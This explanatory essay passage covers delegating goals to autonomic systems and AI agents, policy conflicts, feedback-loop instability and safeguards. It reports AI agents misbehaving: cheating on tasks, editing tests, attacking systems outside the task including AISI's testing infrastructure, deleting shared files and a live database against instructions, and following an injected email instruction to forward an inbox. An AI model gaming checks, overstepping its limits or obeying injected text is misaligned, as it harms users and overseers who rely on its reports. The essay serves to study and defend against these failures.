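Language models appear to make all this unnecessary, because an owner can tell an AI agent to keep the site quick during the sale without overspending, and give no numbers, much as Horn had hoped in 2001. This works best where the missing information is common knowledge. A model trained on a large amount of human writing can infer that a shop needs its product photographs, and that deleting the order records is a bad way to speed up a database. It would probably flag a value of 110 that came after 2, 6 and 9. Kephart and Chess did not explain how a system would acquire deep-seated notions of acceptable behaviour, and training on human writing is the most convincing answer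 so far.

Common knowledge does not include how much these owners care about speed. Under their utility function, going from 15 servers to 18 buys $10 worth of speed for $3. Another shop might value the same improvement at $2, and it should stay at 15. Yet both owners could give an agent the same instruction in plain English. If the agent asks them which they mean, it has to elicit preferences again. If it guesses, it adds a number that nobody wrote down, so nobody can find and correct it as they could the 110. Plain English therefore solves part of the elicitation problem, because people no longer have to list what everyone knows, but they still have to decide which trade-offs they would accept.

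Complaints from users give a rough idea of how the guesses go wrong. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, labelling 43 per cent as overeagerness, 17 per cent as destructive actions and only 6 per cent as reward hacking, which means passing the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose. The reports are unverified, and they probably understate reward hacking relative to overeagerness, because users can easily see when an agent did too much but may never notice that it cheated. About 41 per cent of the reports involved no real damage, and 3 per cent described severe harm.

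People who delegate larger jobs often add an automatic test to their English instructions, as in the programming loops that Macedo classified. The test is a goal policy and shares the weakness of all goal policies, which is that every state that passes is equally acceptable, including one in which the agent has edited the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) mainly studied how cheating spreads between agents, but also found that 33 per cent of agents cheated before they had seen any other agent's work. They had read that work which passed the visible tests would count as accepted.

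### Goals misread and goals evaded

An agent may follow a task's literal wording but miss what its user wanted because it misread the request. It may also state a rule correctly in its written reasoning and then break it. These failures can look identical from outside, but they need different remedies. Better wording can prevent a misreading, and the US standards agency NIST advises people who test agents to close loopholes in their tasks and set clear rules in the prompt. Better wording helps much less when the agent understood the rule and broke it anyway.

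The widest current comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary as cheating. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

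| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be noise. Vague tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because all the models faced the same scenarios and some nearly always handled whatever the instructions left open acceptably. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

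Researchers cannot tell from the rates whether the other models misread their tasks or evaded them. The agent that deleted the shared file may have missed the signs that another team needed it, or it may have seen them and gone ahead. To find out, researchers need to read what the model wrote while it was working.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters. Each test has rules about what the model may attack and how. Another language model read the full records and flagged any step that broke the rules or went outside the task. Every model tried to cheat in some of its attempts without being prompted to. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the exercise, including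 the one they were running on. The monitoring model may have missed cases, so the true rates of cheating could be higher.

AISI found evidence that models both misread rules and evaded them. When researchers questioned the models afterwards, the models often admitted an action but described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding. They called their cheating wrong less than half the time. In other cases, a model asked in its written reasoning whether a step would count as cheating, then took the step anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions and then carrying them out. Claude Mythos Preview's behavior is hard to call a misunderstanding, because it recognized the rules but treated its own exceptions to them as acceptable.

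It is unclear how common each kind is. The models often wrote nothing about the step in question, and an explanation given afterwards may not be the real cause. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable. This counts against misreading as the main explanation, because more capable models should understand the rules better and so cheat less. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal, which fits Gray Swan's results, where models from the same company differ widely.

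Warnings in the prompt are also limited because people can describe only the shortcuts they have thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks and varies how much detail the prompt gives about them. Software can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on anyone's judgement. Researchers can therefore check whether a warning about one kind of cheating also deters kinds it does not mention. The shop's owners also need protection against shortcuts they did not mention, because an agent told not to delete photographs could still shrink them until nobody can see the products.

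In AISI's most striking case, the people who set the task had misconfigured a test so that no solution existed. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Kephart and Chess had said that a system should guard against goals that are impossible with the resources it has. In cases such as overload, they wanted it to explain the problem to its operators and suggest alternatives. Nothing about AISI's task prevented the model from reporting that it could not find a solution.

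## Policies that conflict, need exceptions or are tampered with

A task can also be impossible because two of its instructions conflict. Engineers knew this problem from policy-based management, in which administrators keep a system's rules separate from its program so they can change the rules while the system runs. Researchers began developing this approach for computer networks in the late 1980s, and autonomic computing adopted it as the way for people to direct self-managing systems.

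*Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems*, a review that Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari drafted in 2013, describes the standard design. Administrators write policies and store them in a repository. When a program requests an action, an enforcement point intercepts the request and forwards it to a decision point, which checks it against the stored policies. The enforcement point then allows or blocks the action. Goujon's gate and policy engine for AI agents divide the work in much the same way.

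### Permissions and duties

Ponder, a language for writing such policies, grew out of ten years of research at Imperial College London. *The Ponder Policy Specification Language* (Damianou, Dulay and colleagues, 2000) separates permissions from duties. An authorisation policy permits or forbids a subject, such as a person or an autonomic manager, to perform an action on a target. An obligation policy specifies what a subject must do when an event occurs, which makes it a kind of action policy. In one example, the security administrator must disable an account and record the incident after three failed logins in a row.

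Authorisations and obligations also differ in who enforces them. The target's own access control enforces an authorisation, so a ban can hold even against a hostile subject. An obligation depends on the subject to carry it out. In *Trust and Security Policy Specification for Internet Applications*, a set of slides from 2001, Sloman noted that obligations assume "well behaved subjects with no freedom of choice". That fairly described an autonomic manager running fixed rules, but it doesn't describe an AI agent.

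Ponder has a third type, the refrain policy, for bans that the target cannot be trusted to enforce. For example, test engineers must not show results to analysts during testing. The analysts would accept the results, so the engineers have to withhold them. A ban written into an AI agent's prompt works like a refrain policy, because the agent has to apply it to itself. A gate in front of the shop's servers can turn the same ban into an authorisation policy, but a gate cannot make an agent carry out a duty.

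### A security patch in the middle of a sale

Suppose the shop has these two policies:

| | Duty to patch | Ban on restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Obligation | Negative authorisation |
| Subject | The autonomic manager | The autonomic manager |
| Target | All servers | Web servers |
| Action | Install the patch and restart | Restart |
| Condition | Within 24 hours of a security patch's release | While a sale is on |

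*Conflict analysis for management policies* (Lupu and Sloman, 1997) describes a tool that looks for such clashes. A conflict is possible wherever the subjects, targets and actions of two policies overlap and one policy requires or permits what the other forbids. Software can find these overlaps before any patch arrives by comparing the written policies. Here it would find that both policies name the manager, the web servers and the restart. If the duty had said only "install the patch", the comparison would have found no conflict, because the software would also need the information that installing a patch involves a restart.

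Lupu and Sloman pointed out that overlapping policies don't always conflict, and they wanted to spare administrators the harmless overlaps. If the sale lasts six hours, the manager can wait until it ends and still patch on time. If it lasts 60 hours, any patch released in the first 36 is due before the sale ends, so the manager must break one of the policies. To tell these cases apart, the tool has to reason about the conditions as well as the names. Sixteen years after Lupu and Sloman, Bradshaw and colleagues still listed conflicts under arbitrary conditions as a significant challenge.

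Sloman's slides list three ways to settle a conflict automatically. One is explicit priorities, where the owners rank the policies and the manager follows the higher one. If the duty ranks higher, the manager restarts servers at the height of the sale, even to fix a trivial flaw. If the ban ranks higher, the shop may run with a known flaw for 60 hours while attackers exploit it. The right choice depends on how serious the flaw is, which a fixed ranking cannot reflect.

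Rankings are also hard to maintain. KAoS, a policy system that Bradshaw and Uszok helped to develop, at first ranked policies only by number. People struggled to choose meaningful numbers, especially when they combined many policies from different sources. The developers therefore added more general rules, such as letting an administrator's policies outrank a user's. Having no ranking can be worse. In a 1999 slide from the IETF, which sets internet standards, one policy gives engineers bronze service and another gives John, who is an engineer, gold. If neither policy has priority, John's service might change at 3 a.m. "for no good reason".

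Letting the more specific policy win feels natural when one policy is plainly an exception to the other. In Sloman's example, students are banned from rebooting workstations, but a student named Smith may reboot those used for a project. The permission covers one of the students and some of the workstations, so it wins. The shop's policies don't fit this pattern because the ban covers fewer machines, while the duty covers fewer restarts, namely those after a patch. If the software compares only the machines, the ban wins. But if an administrator later rewrites the duty to list the checkout server by name, the duty wins on that server, although nobody intended to change the outcome.

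The last option is to let prohibitions override any conflicting policy. This is useful for withdrawing someone's access and works when doing nothing is safe, but during the sale, doing nothing leaves the hole open. Sloman also noted that this rule allows no exceptions to a ban, so Smith could never reboot anything.

All three methods determine which policy to follow without looking for another plan. For example, the manager could probably restart the web servers one at a time at four in the morning without any customer noticing, which would serve the purpose of the ban even though it breaks the wording.

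Policies can conflict even when none of them forbids what another requires or permits. Lupu and Sloman give the example of one policy that lets a manager sign cheques and another that lets the same manager approve payments. Each is acceptable alone, but together they defeat the principle that two people should be involved. Software can detect this conflict only if someone has written another policy listing which permissions must not be combined.

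Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, described a harder case, in which plans conflict. A database has to answer a set number of queries a minute and make a full backup every 24 hours. One part of its manager calculates that the queries need 25 per cent more bandwidth and 10 per cent more memory. Another decides to start the backup at once and run it at high priority. The two decisions use different terms, and the manager may have made them at different times, so it is difficult even to tell whether they conflict. Kephart called this a fundamentally hard problem and offered no solution.

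### From a broad aim to a rule, and then to its exceptions

The shop's two policies probably began as the broader aims of keeping customers' data safe and keeping the shop open. These aims don't obviously conflict until someone turns them into rules, a process called policy refinement. In a scheme that Bradshaw and colleagues describe, the owners would break data safety down into parts such as prompt patching and limited access to orders (decomposition). They would then express each part as actions the shop's software can perform (operationalisation) and assign those actions to particular managers and enforcement points (distribution).

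All of this requires knowledge that the aim doesn't contain, such as which machines hold customer data, how quickly attackers exploit a new flaw and whether a patch needs a restart. A program can do the translation only if somebody has given it a model of the system and rules for breaking aims down, and both go out of date as the system changes. Bradshaw and colleagues judged full automation impractical except in simple scenarios, and thought tools to help people with the work were a better near-term goal.

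Kephart concluded that writing policy would be "a much more iterative process than many have imagined". He based this on early fieldwork by a team at IBM's Almaden laboratory, led by Paul Maglio, which had been watching system administrators plan upgrades and diagnose problems. Kephart reported that administrators could have all sorts of reasons to postpone a patch, even under a rule as simple-sounding as "Update the operating system every four months". The patch might be incompatible with other software, or the system might be too busy to take down.

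The shop's patching rule would develop in the same way. The owners start with a 24-hour deadline, then add an exception for sales. After an attack during a sale, they add an exception to the exception for flaws that criminals are already exploiting. Then an urgent patch breaks the payment software, so they require a six-hour test first, which counts toward the 24 hours. Each revision is sensible, but each can create a new conflict with another policy. Aphale, Norman and Sensoy, in *Goal Directed Conflict Resolution and Policy Refinement*, called conflicts practically unavoidable, even when experts write the policies.

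*Policy-based IT Automation*, a 2008 paper by the Almaden researchers Kandogan, Bailey and colleagues, describes how administrators coped with such problems. The researchers made 16 field visits to corporate, university and government data centres, where they observed and interviewed more than 30 administrators and others. In one case they describe in detail, Ryan, a storage designer, had a policy of giving each customer the reliability and efficiency they would have if the whole shared system were theirs. The policy did not specify how much performance was enough, so he had to decide.

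When a customer asked for four terabytes of storage, Ryan found that the customer's name for the server differed by one letter from the name in an automatically updated database. He trusted the customer's version because a separate hardware identifier matched and he knew that the database sometimes recorded a different kind of name. A program with a rule to trust the database would have chosen the other name and risked giving storage to the wrong server, the mistake Ryan was trying to avoid. Kandogan and colleagues concluded that people often leave policies vague on purpose and rely on someone's judgement to fill the gap. They wanted automated systems to recognize where they needed that judgement and hand over smoothly to a person. One episode cannot show how often this happens, and the evidence comes from the same research group as Kephart's, but the episode explains why longer lists of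 exceptions would not have been enough.

Policy-based management spread unevenly. Bradshaw and colleagues wrote in 2013 that there was "still no real large-scale deployment" of it. They almost certainly didn't mean every kind of policy, because in the same review they call XACML, a language mainly for permissions, one of the most widely used for access control. Permissions were easier to adopt because software can answer a request to read a file with yes or no, while deciding when to patch a busy shop's software takes more knowledge.

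### Altered policies and fraudulent persuasion

Policies also give attackers a new target. An intruder who breaks into one of the shop's 15 web servers controls only that server, but one who can edit the patching policy could change the address from which the manager downloads patches. Within a day, the manager would install the intruder's software on every machine, and its log would show that it had followed policy throughout. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Kephart and Chess warned that an attacker who manipulated high-level policies could gain far more power than in an ordinary system. They suggested that computer security might need a new subfield to prevent fraud and "the fraudulent persuasion of autonomic elements", though they cited no actual attack.

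Ponder already offered some protection against altered policies, because it treats stored policies as objects that need their own permissions. In one example, only network administrators may load, remove, enable or disable the policies for a group of switches. Persuasion is harder to prevent because the attacker doesn't change the policies. If the shop's manager checks a shared calendar for sales, anyone who can add a fake sale to the calendar can use the ban on restarts to stop the manager from patching.

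AI agents are much easier to manipulate than autonomic managers. An autonomic manager receives policies and measurements separately and in different formats, but a language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it reads as text, so it may treat a sentence in a web page or an email as an instruction. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in material that an agent will read, which is called indirect prompt injection.

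*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the attack with an office assistant. A user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. In it, Alice asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent forwards it, then posts the summary as requested, so the user sees a completed task and may never learn of the theft.

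An injected instruction is close to what Kephart and Chess called fraudulent persuasion, but it may affect only the current task, whereas a changed policy affects every later decision. It becomes more like a changed policy if the agent saves the instruction in its notes, or if a model that reads the same emails writes the agent's rules. Injecting an instruction also takes much less access. An intruder has to break into the repository to alter the shop's policy, but can reach an agent that reads customer reviews just by writing one.

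### Machine-enforced rules for agents

Researchers have responded with policy languages for AI agents that resemble the older ones. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. When the trigger occurs and the check is true, the software can stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action or have the language model reconsider. For example, if the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the user has to confirm.

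The shop could use such a rule for its patching conflict. If the agent is about to restart a server during a sale, the software would refer the decision to an administrator, who can consider how serious the flaw is and how busy the shop is at that hour. Kandogan and colleagues recommended this sort of handover, but it requires someone to be available to respond.

Wang and colleagues first tested hand-written rules on an agent that writes and runs programs. Given 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories the rules flagged nothing because the agent had left out the fault it had been told to include. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91 per cent of the programs. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 to run because they were harmless. Checking a rule took about 0.003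 seconds, while an average run of the agent took 25 seconds.

In a second test, an agent controlling a household robot carried out up to 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks in a category without the rules. With them it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 59 to 54 per cent. These are good results for known dangers, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk they tested, so the results are weaker evidence about dangers nobody has described.

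They also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules, which is policy refinement by a language model. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky programs, but prevented a self-driving car from breaking traffic laws in only five of eight scenarios. Some rules were too narrow and others too broad. When the model was shown examples of sensitive files, it sometimes protected only those files and not similar ones. When it was given a vague instruction about not pouring liquids unsafely, it banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors.

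Rules in AgentSpec can also conflict. The software applies every rule whose conditions hold, and Wang and colleagues describe no way to rank them. As in the shop example, one rule could require a restart when a patch arrives while another blocks restarts during a sale.

Progent, which Shi and colleagues built, concentrates on permissions. Its policies list which tools an agent may call and with what inputs, and Progent blocks all other calls by default. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In an office example, the agent may at first only search for Alice's email. After reading it, the agent needs permission to read recent messages and post on Slack. When it learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", the policy narrows so that the agent can post only to that name.

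Since the model that proposes these changes also reads the emails, an attacker could use an email to get it to add a permission. Shi and colleagues therefore let it narrow the policy freely but require approval for any change that widens it. A solver, a program that works out logical consequences, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. In the example, permission to send email to an outside address would count as widening, and the approver could refuse it.

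Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, another such test. The agents remained about as useful as before. Only 6 per cent of the policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval. Keeping approvals rare matters if the approver is a person, because the people in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they handled more requests.

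The approver still has a difficult decision, because the legitimate request to use Slack and the malicious request to forward the inbox both came from emails, and both would widen the policy. Progent can also handle such changes automatically, but approving them all would let the attack through, and refusing them all would stop the agent from posting the summary. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 paper, warns that hostile text in a tool's results may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen its rules. Mandatory approval reduces that risk only to the extent that the approver can recognize an attack.

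According to the same paper, hand-written policies remain prone to error, although Progent includes a tool that finds rules with overlapping conditions, much as Lupu and Sloman's tool did. The paper also notes that Progent checks only tool calls, not the text an agent writes. In the office example, the final policy fixes who receives the Slack message but allows any content. If a hidden instruction led the agent to tell Alice that a supplier's bank details had changed, the message would therefore pass every check.

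## When one adaptive loop overreacts

An autonomic manager can do damage even when its policy is sound and nobody has tampered with it, because each correction changes the system that the next one acts on. Runaway adaptation is automatic adjustment that moves a system further from its goal, or does increasing harm, instead of settling.

The shop's manager might repeatedly rent too many servers and then release too many, which engineers call oscillation. In a self-reinforcing overload, the response to a slowdown adds to the load, as when customers reload a slow page. A manager can also reason correctly from a wrong reading. If a faulty sensor reports that nobody is visiting the shop, the manager will release servers in the middle of the sale. These problems need different remedies. Gentler corrections can stop an oscillation, but if the reading is wrong, the manager will still release the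 servers, only more slowly.

### Gain and delay

Suppose the shop runs on five servers overnight and a morning sale needs 15, so it is 10 servers short. In each round, the manager measures the gap and corrects by 1.5 times that amount, perhaps because its designer wanted a quick response. It first rents 15 servers, which leaves five too many, a gap of −5. It then releases 7.5 (ignoring that servers come in whole numbers). The gap goes from 10 to −5, 2.5 and −1.25, and soon settles near zero.

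Now suppose the manager follows the same rule, but its readings are one round old. It reads a gap of 10 and rents 15 servers. In the next round it still reads a gap of 10 and rents another 15, although the shop already has too many. The gap runs 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.25, and its swings keep growing.

Control engineers call the multiplier the gain, K. With fresh readings, each gap depends only on the one before:

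`next gap = (1 − K) × gap`

The gap shrinks if 1 − K lies between −1 and 1, so K must be between 0 and 2. With readings one round old, the manager corrects the previous gap instead:

`next gap = gap − K × previous gap`

Whether the loop settles depends on the solutions of z² − z + K = 0, where K is the gain and z is the ratio of each gap to the one before. If K is above 1/4, the solutions are complex numbers of size √K, so the gap swings back and forth, and the swings change by a factor of √K each round. They shrink only if K is below 1, and at a gain of 1.5 they grow by about 22 per cent a round. If K is between 0 and 1/4, the gap closes without swinging. One round of delay therefore halves the safe range of gains.

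The most obvious design sets K to 1, so that each correction equals the measured gap. This closes the gap in one round if the readings are fresh, but with old readings the gap cycles endlessly through 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10.

The gain also depends on how strongly the system responds, which can change even when the manager doesn't. Suppose the manager assumes that each server handles 100 requests a second, but a software update has raised this to 200. When the shop is short of capacity by 1,000 requests a second, the manager rents 10 servers, which leaves the shop with 1,000 more than it needs. The manager then releases 10 servers, and the shop is short again. The designer chose a gain of 1, but the real gain is now 2, so capacity keeps swinging between too little and too much even when the manager's readings are up to date.

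Delays caused trouble in practice too. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes scripts that tested new clusters of servers and ran a matching repair whenever a test failed. Teams could run them every 15 minutes. The delay between a test, its repair and the next test made some results unreliable, and a repair that followed a false failure could leave the cluster in an inconsistent state. As a useful safeguard, the scripts stopped and notified a person after a repair had failed several times.

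### Choosing a safe correction

Control theory lets designers work out a safe gain before they connect the manager. Joseph Hellerstein, Yixin Diao and colleagues at IBM applied it to servers in the early 2000s and explained their methods in a 2004 textbook, *Feedback Control of Computing Systems*. One of their controllers kept the Apache web server's processor and memory use near chosen levels by adjusting how many clients the server handled at once and how long it kept idle connections open.

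The engineers vary the settings and record how the server responds. They fit equations to these measurements, then choose gains for which the equations are stable. Calculation replaces much of the trial and error in tuning a server, but stability is guaranteed only as long as the equations describe the server.

*Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems* (2025) argues that designers of any system that holds a quantity at a target should have to show that the target is achievable, that corrections move the system towards it, and that this remains true when something outside disturbs the system. When the shop receives 2,600 requests each second, it can't meet its target whatever the gain, because 20 servers can't answer that many. The paper criticises the MAPE architecture for not requiring designers to explain how they achieve control. It also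 accepts that a complete mathematical analysis is not feasible for modern adaptive software, where the relationships are more complicated than in a simple control loop.

Engineers therefore add cruder protections. A dead band is a range of small gaps that the manager ignores. A cooling-off period makes it wait after each change, and a rate limit caps how much it can change at once. The table shows these protections applied to the shop's manager with a gain of 1.5 and readings one round old.

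| Protection | Gap in successive rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.25 | The swings grow |
| Gain lowered to 0.5 | 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25, 0 | Settles after a small overshoot |
| Cooling-off: act every second round | 10, −5, −5, 2.5, 2.5, −1.25 | Settles at half the speed |
| Rate limit: at most two servers a round | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0, −2, −2, 0, 2, 2, 0 | Swings by two servers forever |
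| The same rate limit, and a dead band of two servers | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0, 0 | Settles |
| Cost limit: at most 20 servers in total | 10, −5, −5, 2.5, 10, 6.25, −5, −5 | Swings between 5 and 20 servers forever |

The owners already have the cost limit, and it stops the swings from growing. But the shop still alternates between paying for five idle servers and being ten short. The manager never breaks the limit, so an owner who checks only the hourly bill would not see a problem. With the rate limit, the shop takes five rounds to get the servers it needs, while customers wait.

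### Disconnecting a runaway loop

These protections assume that the designer knows roughly how the system behaves. Heo and Abdelzaher presented AdaptGuard in 2009 for cases where a software fault makes that assumption false. It monitors an adaptive system from outside and needs no prior model of it. When it predicts instability, it identifies the loop responsible, disconnects it and substitutes a conservative fixed setting. In the shop, this could mean holding the number of servers at 20 until an engineer finds the fault. That would cost $5 an hour more than running the 15 servers the sale needs, but less than losing customers.

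Heo and Abdelzaher tested AdaptGuard by injecting software faults into systems that ordinary adaptation loops were managing. It anticipated the instability, but the researchers had chosen the faults themselves. Heo's doctoral thesis, *Performance composability* (2011), which includes AdaptGuard, also describes a performance problem that arose when an admission controller, which decides how many requests a server accepts, worked against Linux's own overload protection. Heo considered such surprises likely even in carefully designed systems, because a routine software update can invalidate the designer's assumptions.

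A fixed setting is safe only if somebody has chosen it well. Twenty servers would be a poor choice if the database were the bottleneck.

### Learning without experimenting on customers

A manager could also learn how its system behaves instead of relying on an engineer's model. Reinforcement learning requires it to try some actions that it expects to be worse than its current best. Kephart warned in 2005 that this would rarely be acceptable in autonomic systems, because people expect them to work well from the start. He added that learning would be fast enough only if somebody first narrowed a database's hundreds of settings to one or two dozen.

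A single experiment can disrupt the shop. Suppose that during the sale the manager tries running five servers instead of 15 for one minute. The shop receives 1,500 requests a second but can answer only 500, so 60,000 requests pile up. Even with 20 servers, it would then need two minutes to clear them.

IBM's researchers had previously trained a learning system while it was in charge, with one decision in ten made at random. This did little harm in their simple test, but they expected it to do more in more complex systems. *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomic Resource Allocation* (Tesauro, Jong and colleagues, 2006) describes a new approach, in which a conventional model ran the system while software recorded what happened. A neural network then trained on the recording, going through it 10,000 to 20,000 times, and took control only afterwards. The approach is a hybrid because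 the conventional model supplies acceptable decisions from the start and the network learns to improve on them.

The test system divided eight servers among two simulated share-trading sites and a long batch computation, and could change the division every five seconds. The network learned to estimate a decision's value to a trading site from the site's current demand, the number of servers it had and the number it would get. The researchers tested one kind of traffic in which requests arrived at a rate that did not depend on the site's speed, and another in which a limited group of customers each waited for a reply before sending another request.

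| Traffic | Gain in revenue over the best conventional model | Gain when a moved server was unusable for 4.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent requests | 10.0% | 16.4% |
| Customers who wait for replies | 11.9% | 27.9% |

The delay reduced revenue under every method, but it hurt the conventional model more, largely because that model kept moving servers back and forth. Under heavy load, one trading site needed seven servers to earn a good return, while the estimate of what the other site needed fluctuated between one and two. The first site got its seven servers when that estimate was one. When the estimate rose to two, only six servers were left, so the system cut the first site to one and gave five to the batch work. A change of one server in the estimate therefore moved six servers, and each was useless for most of the next five seconds.

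The trained network kept a steady five servers on the busy site. It had learned that the value of a decision depends on the previous one, so it changed the division of servers only when the expected benefit exceeded the loss from switching. This works like a dead band, except that the network learned its width from the data. With the delay and customers who waited for replies, the typical change in a trading site's number of servers between decisions fell from 0.74 to 0.33.

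Tesauro and colleagues also tested a policy that always acted at random. With customers who waited for replies, its decisions lost an average of 23 points each, while the best conventional model made money. Training on records of the random decisions still produced a good network, but no business would want to take such losses to collect those records.

Offline training still leaves a risk, because the network learns only from the recorded conditions and nobody finds out what it will do in new ones until it is in charge. Wang, Hoffmann and Lu (2022) give the example of a self-adaptive web server that was trained only on small requests and could crash when larger ones arrived. The shop would have the same problem if its manager trained on ordinary afternoons and took over just before a sale.

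### Overload that outlasts its cause

Suppose the shop has 15 servers that can together answer 1,500 requests a second, and it receives 1,200. Then the database stops working for a minute. Customers' browsers give up on each page after a few seconds and try again, up to three attempts in all, so the servers soon receive 3,600 requests a second.

The overload continues after the database recovers. The queue is so long that most pages arrive after the browser has timed out, which triggers another attempt. The servers work at full speed, mostly on pages that nobody is waiting for. With three attempts for every page, the shop can clear its queue only if customers request fewer than 500 new pages a second, although it easily handled 1,200 before the fault.

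Nathan Bronson and colleagues named such events metastable failures in 2021. A brief trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own behaviour keeps it there after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, a 2022 paper by Huang and colleagues, described 22 of these failures at 11 organizations. They found that metastable failures had caused at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the previous decade.

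The shop's autonomic manager would probably respond by renting five more servers, the most the owners allow. That raises capacity to 2,000 requests a second, still far below 3,600. The manager would do better to limit retries, discard requests that have waited too long, or turn some customers away until the queue clears. A manager designed only to serve as many requests as possible would rate these measures poorly, because they deliberately serve fewer for a short time.

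Researchers are still working on how to find these loops before they cause an outage. A team at CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, plans to inject faults in separate experiments and join the results into chains to see whether one failure could lead back to itself. It also plans to detect and control loops in running systems when testing has missed them.

### How an empty list erased Google's disks

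Google has published a case in which automation acted on a wrong reading. Google keeps racks of machines in other companies' buildings to store copies of data closer to users. When it retires a rack, software lists the rack's machines and sends the list to a process that permanently erases their disks. According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, the process erased one rack, but a later step failed, so engineers ran the whole procedure again to find out why.

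The software had already retired the machines in the rack, so when it looked for active ones, it found none and passed an empty list to the next program. A bug caused that program to treat an empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines", so it selected every machine of this kind in the world. The later steps worked as designed, and within minutes they had erased all the disks in those machines.

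Users' requests went to Google's main data centres instead, and few people noticed the slower responses during the two days it took to reinstall the machines. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018), a set of slides by two Google engineers, also mentions congestion on the company's internal network. Spare capacity elsewhere did more to limit the damage than anything in the automation.

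A rate limit could have given people time to notice the problem, whereas a lower gain would not have corrected the list. Perot and Schulman describe a separate service, running since 2009, that must approve risky changes before other automation makes them. One rule allows at most 1 per cent of a certain type of network equipment in a data centre to be retired per hour. Under a similar rule, removing all the erased machines would have taken about 100 hours instead of minutes. The service can also check a condition before each action, such as whether a machine is still in use. Another rule, called automatic braking, stops further changes of one type when recent ones have caused damage.

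Google also spent several weeks adding checks and making the procedure idempotent, meaning running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Three years later, automation again took some of these machines out of service by mistake. Google credits the earlier changes with greatly reducing the scale and speed of the second incident.

Checks can rely on misleading signs. To make one large storage cluster faster, Google had configured it to leave the first disk in each machine unused. A year later, a different program assumed that any machine with an unused first disk held no data and was safe to erase, although nobody had guaranteed that this would always be true. The program wiped the whole cluster, but Google had other live copies of the data.

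### Retries, rising costs and growing scope in AI agents

AI agents routinely retry failed actions, and a second attempt may not have the same effect as the first. Google's engineers gave the same command twice, but the first run had changed the list that the second run depended on. An agent that resends an order after a timeout might buy the goods twice, because it cannot tell from the missing reply whether the first order went through.

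Retries also become more expensive as a session goes on, because an agent's software usually resends the earlier conversation to the model with each new result. If every round adds 2,000 tokens, the units of text that models process, the model processes about 2.6 million tokens over 50 rounds and about 10.1 million over 100, nearly four times as many. Discounts for repeated text, or software that shortens the history, can slow the rise in cost. Owners would still do better to limit total spending than to set a limit on each call.

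A more serious problem is that an agent can widen the scope of its actions when it fails. In AISI's misconfigured test, described above, the agent kept working on an unsolvable task until it tried to get into the institute's own infrastructure. A thermostat that cannot reach its target temperature leaves the heating on, but an agent can look for new methods, and each failure gives it a reason to try something it had not considered before. An unachievable goal is therefore more dangerous for an agent than for a controller with one setting.

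Agents also act on wrong readings. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of a project he was building, despite an instruction not to make changes. When he asked why, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and panicked. An agent's later account of its actions may be wrong, but if this one was accurate, the agent made much the same error as Google's software by treating an empty result as a reason for drastic action.

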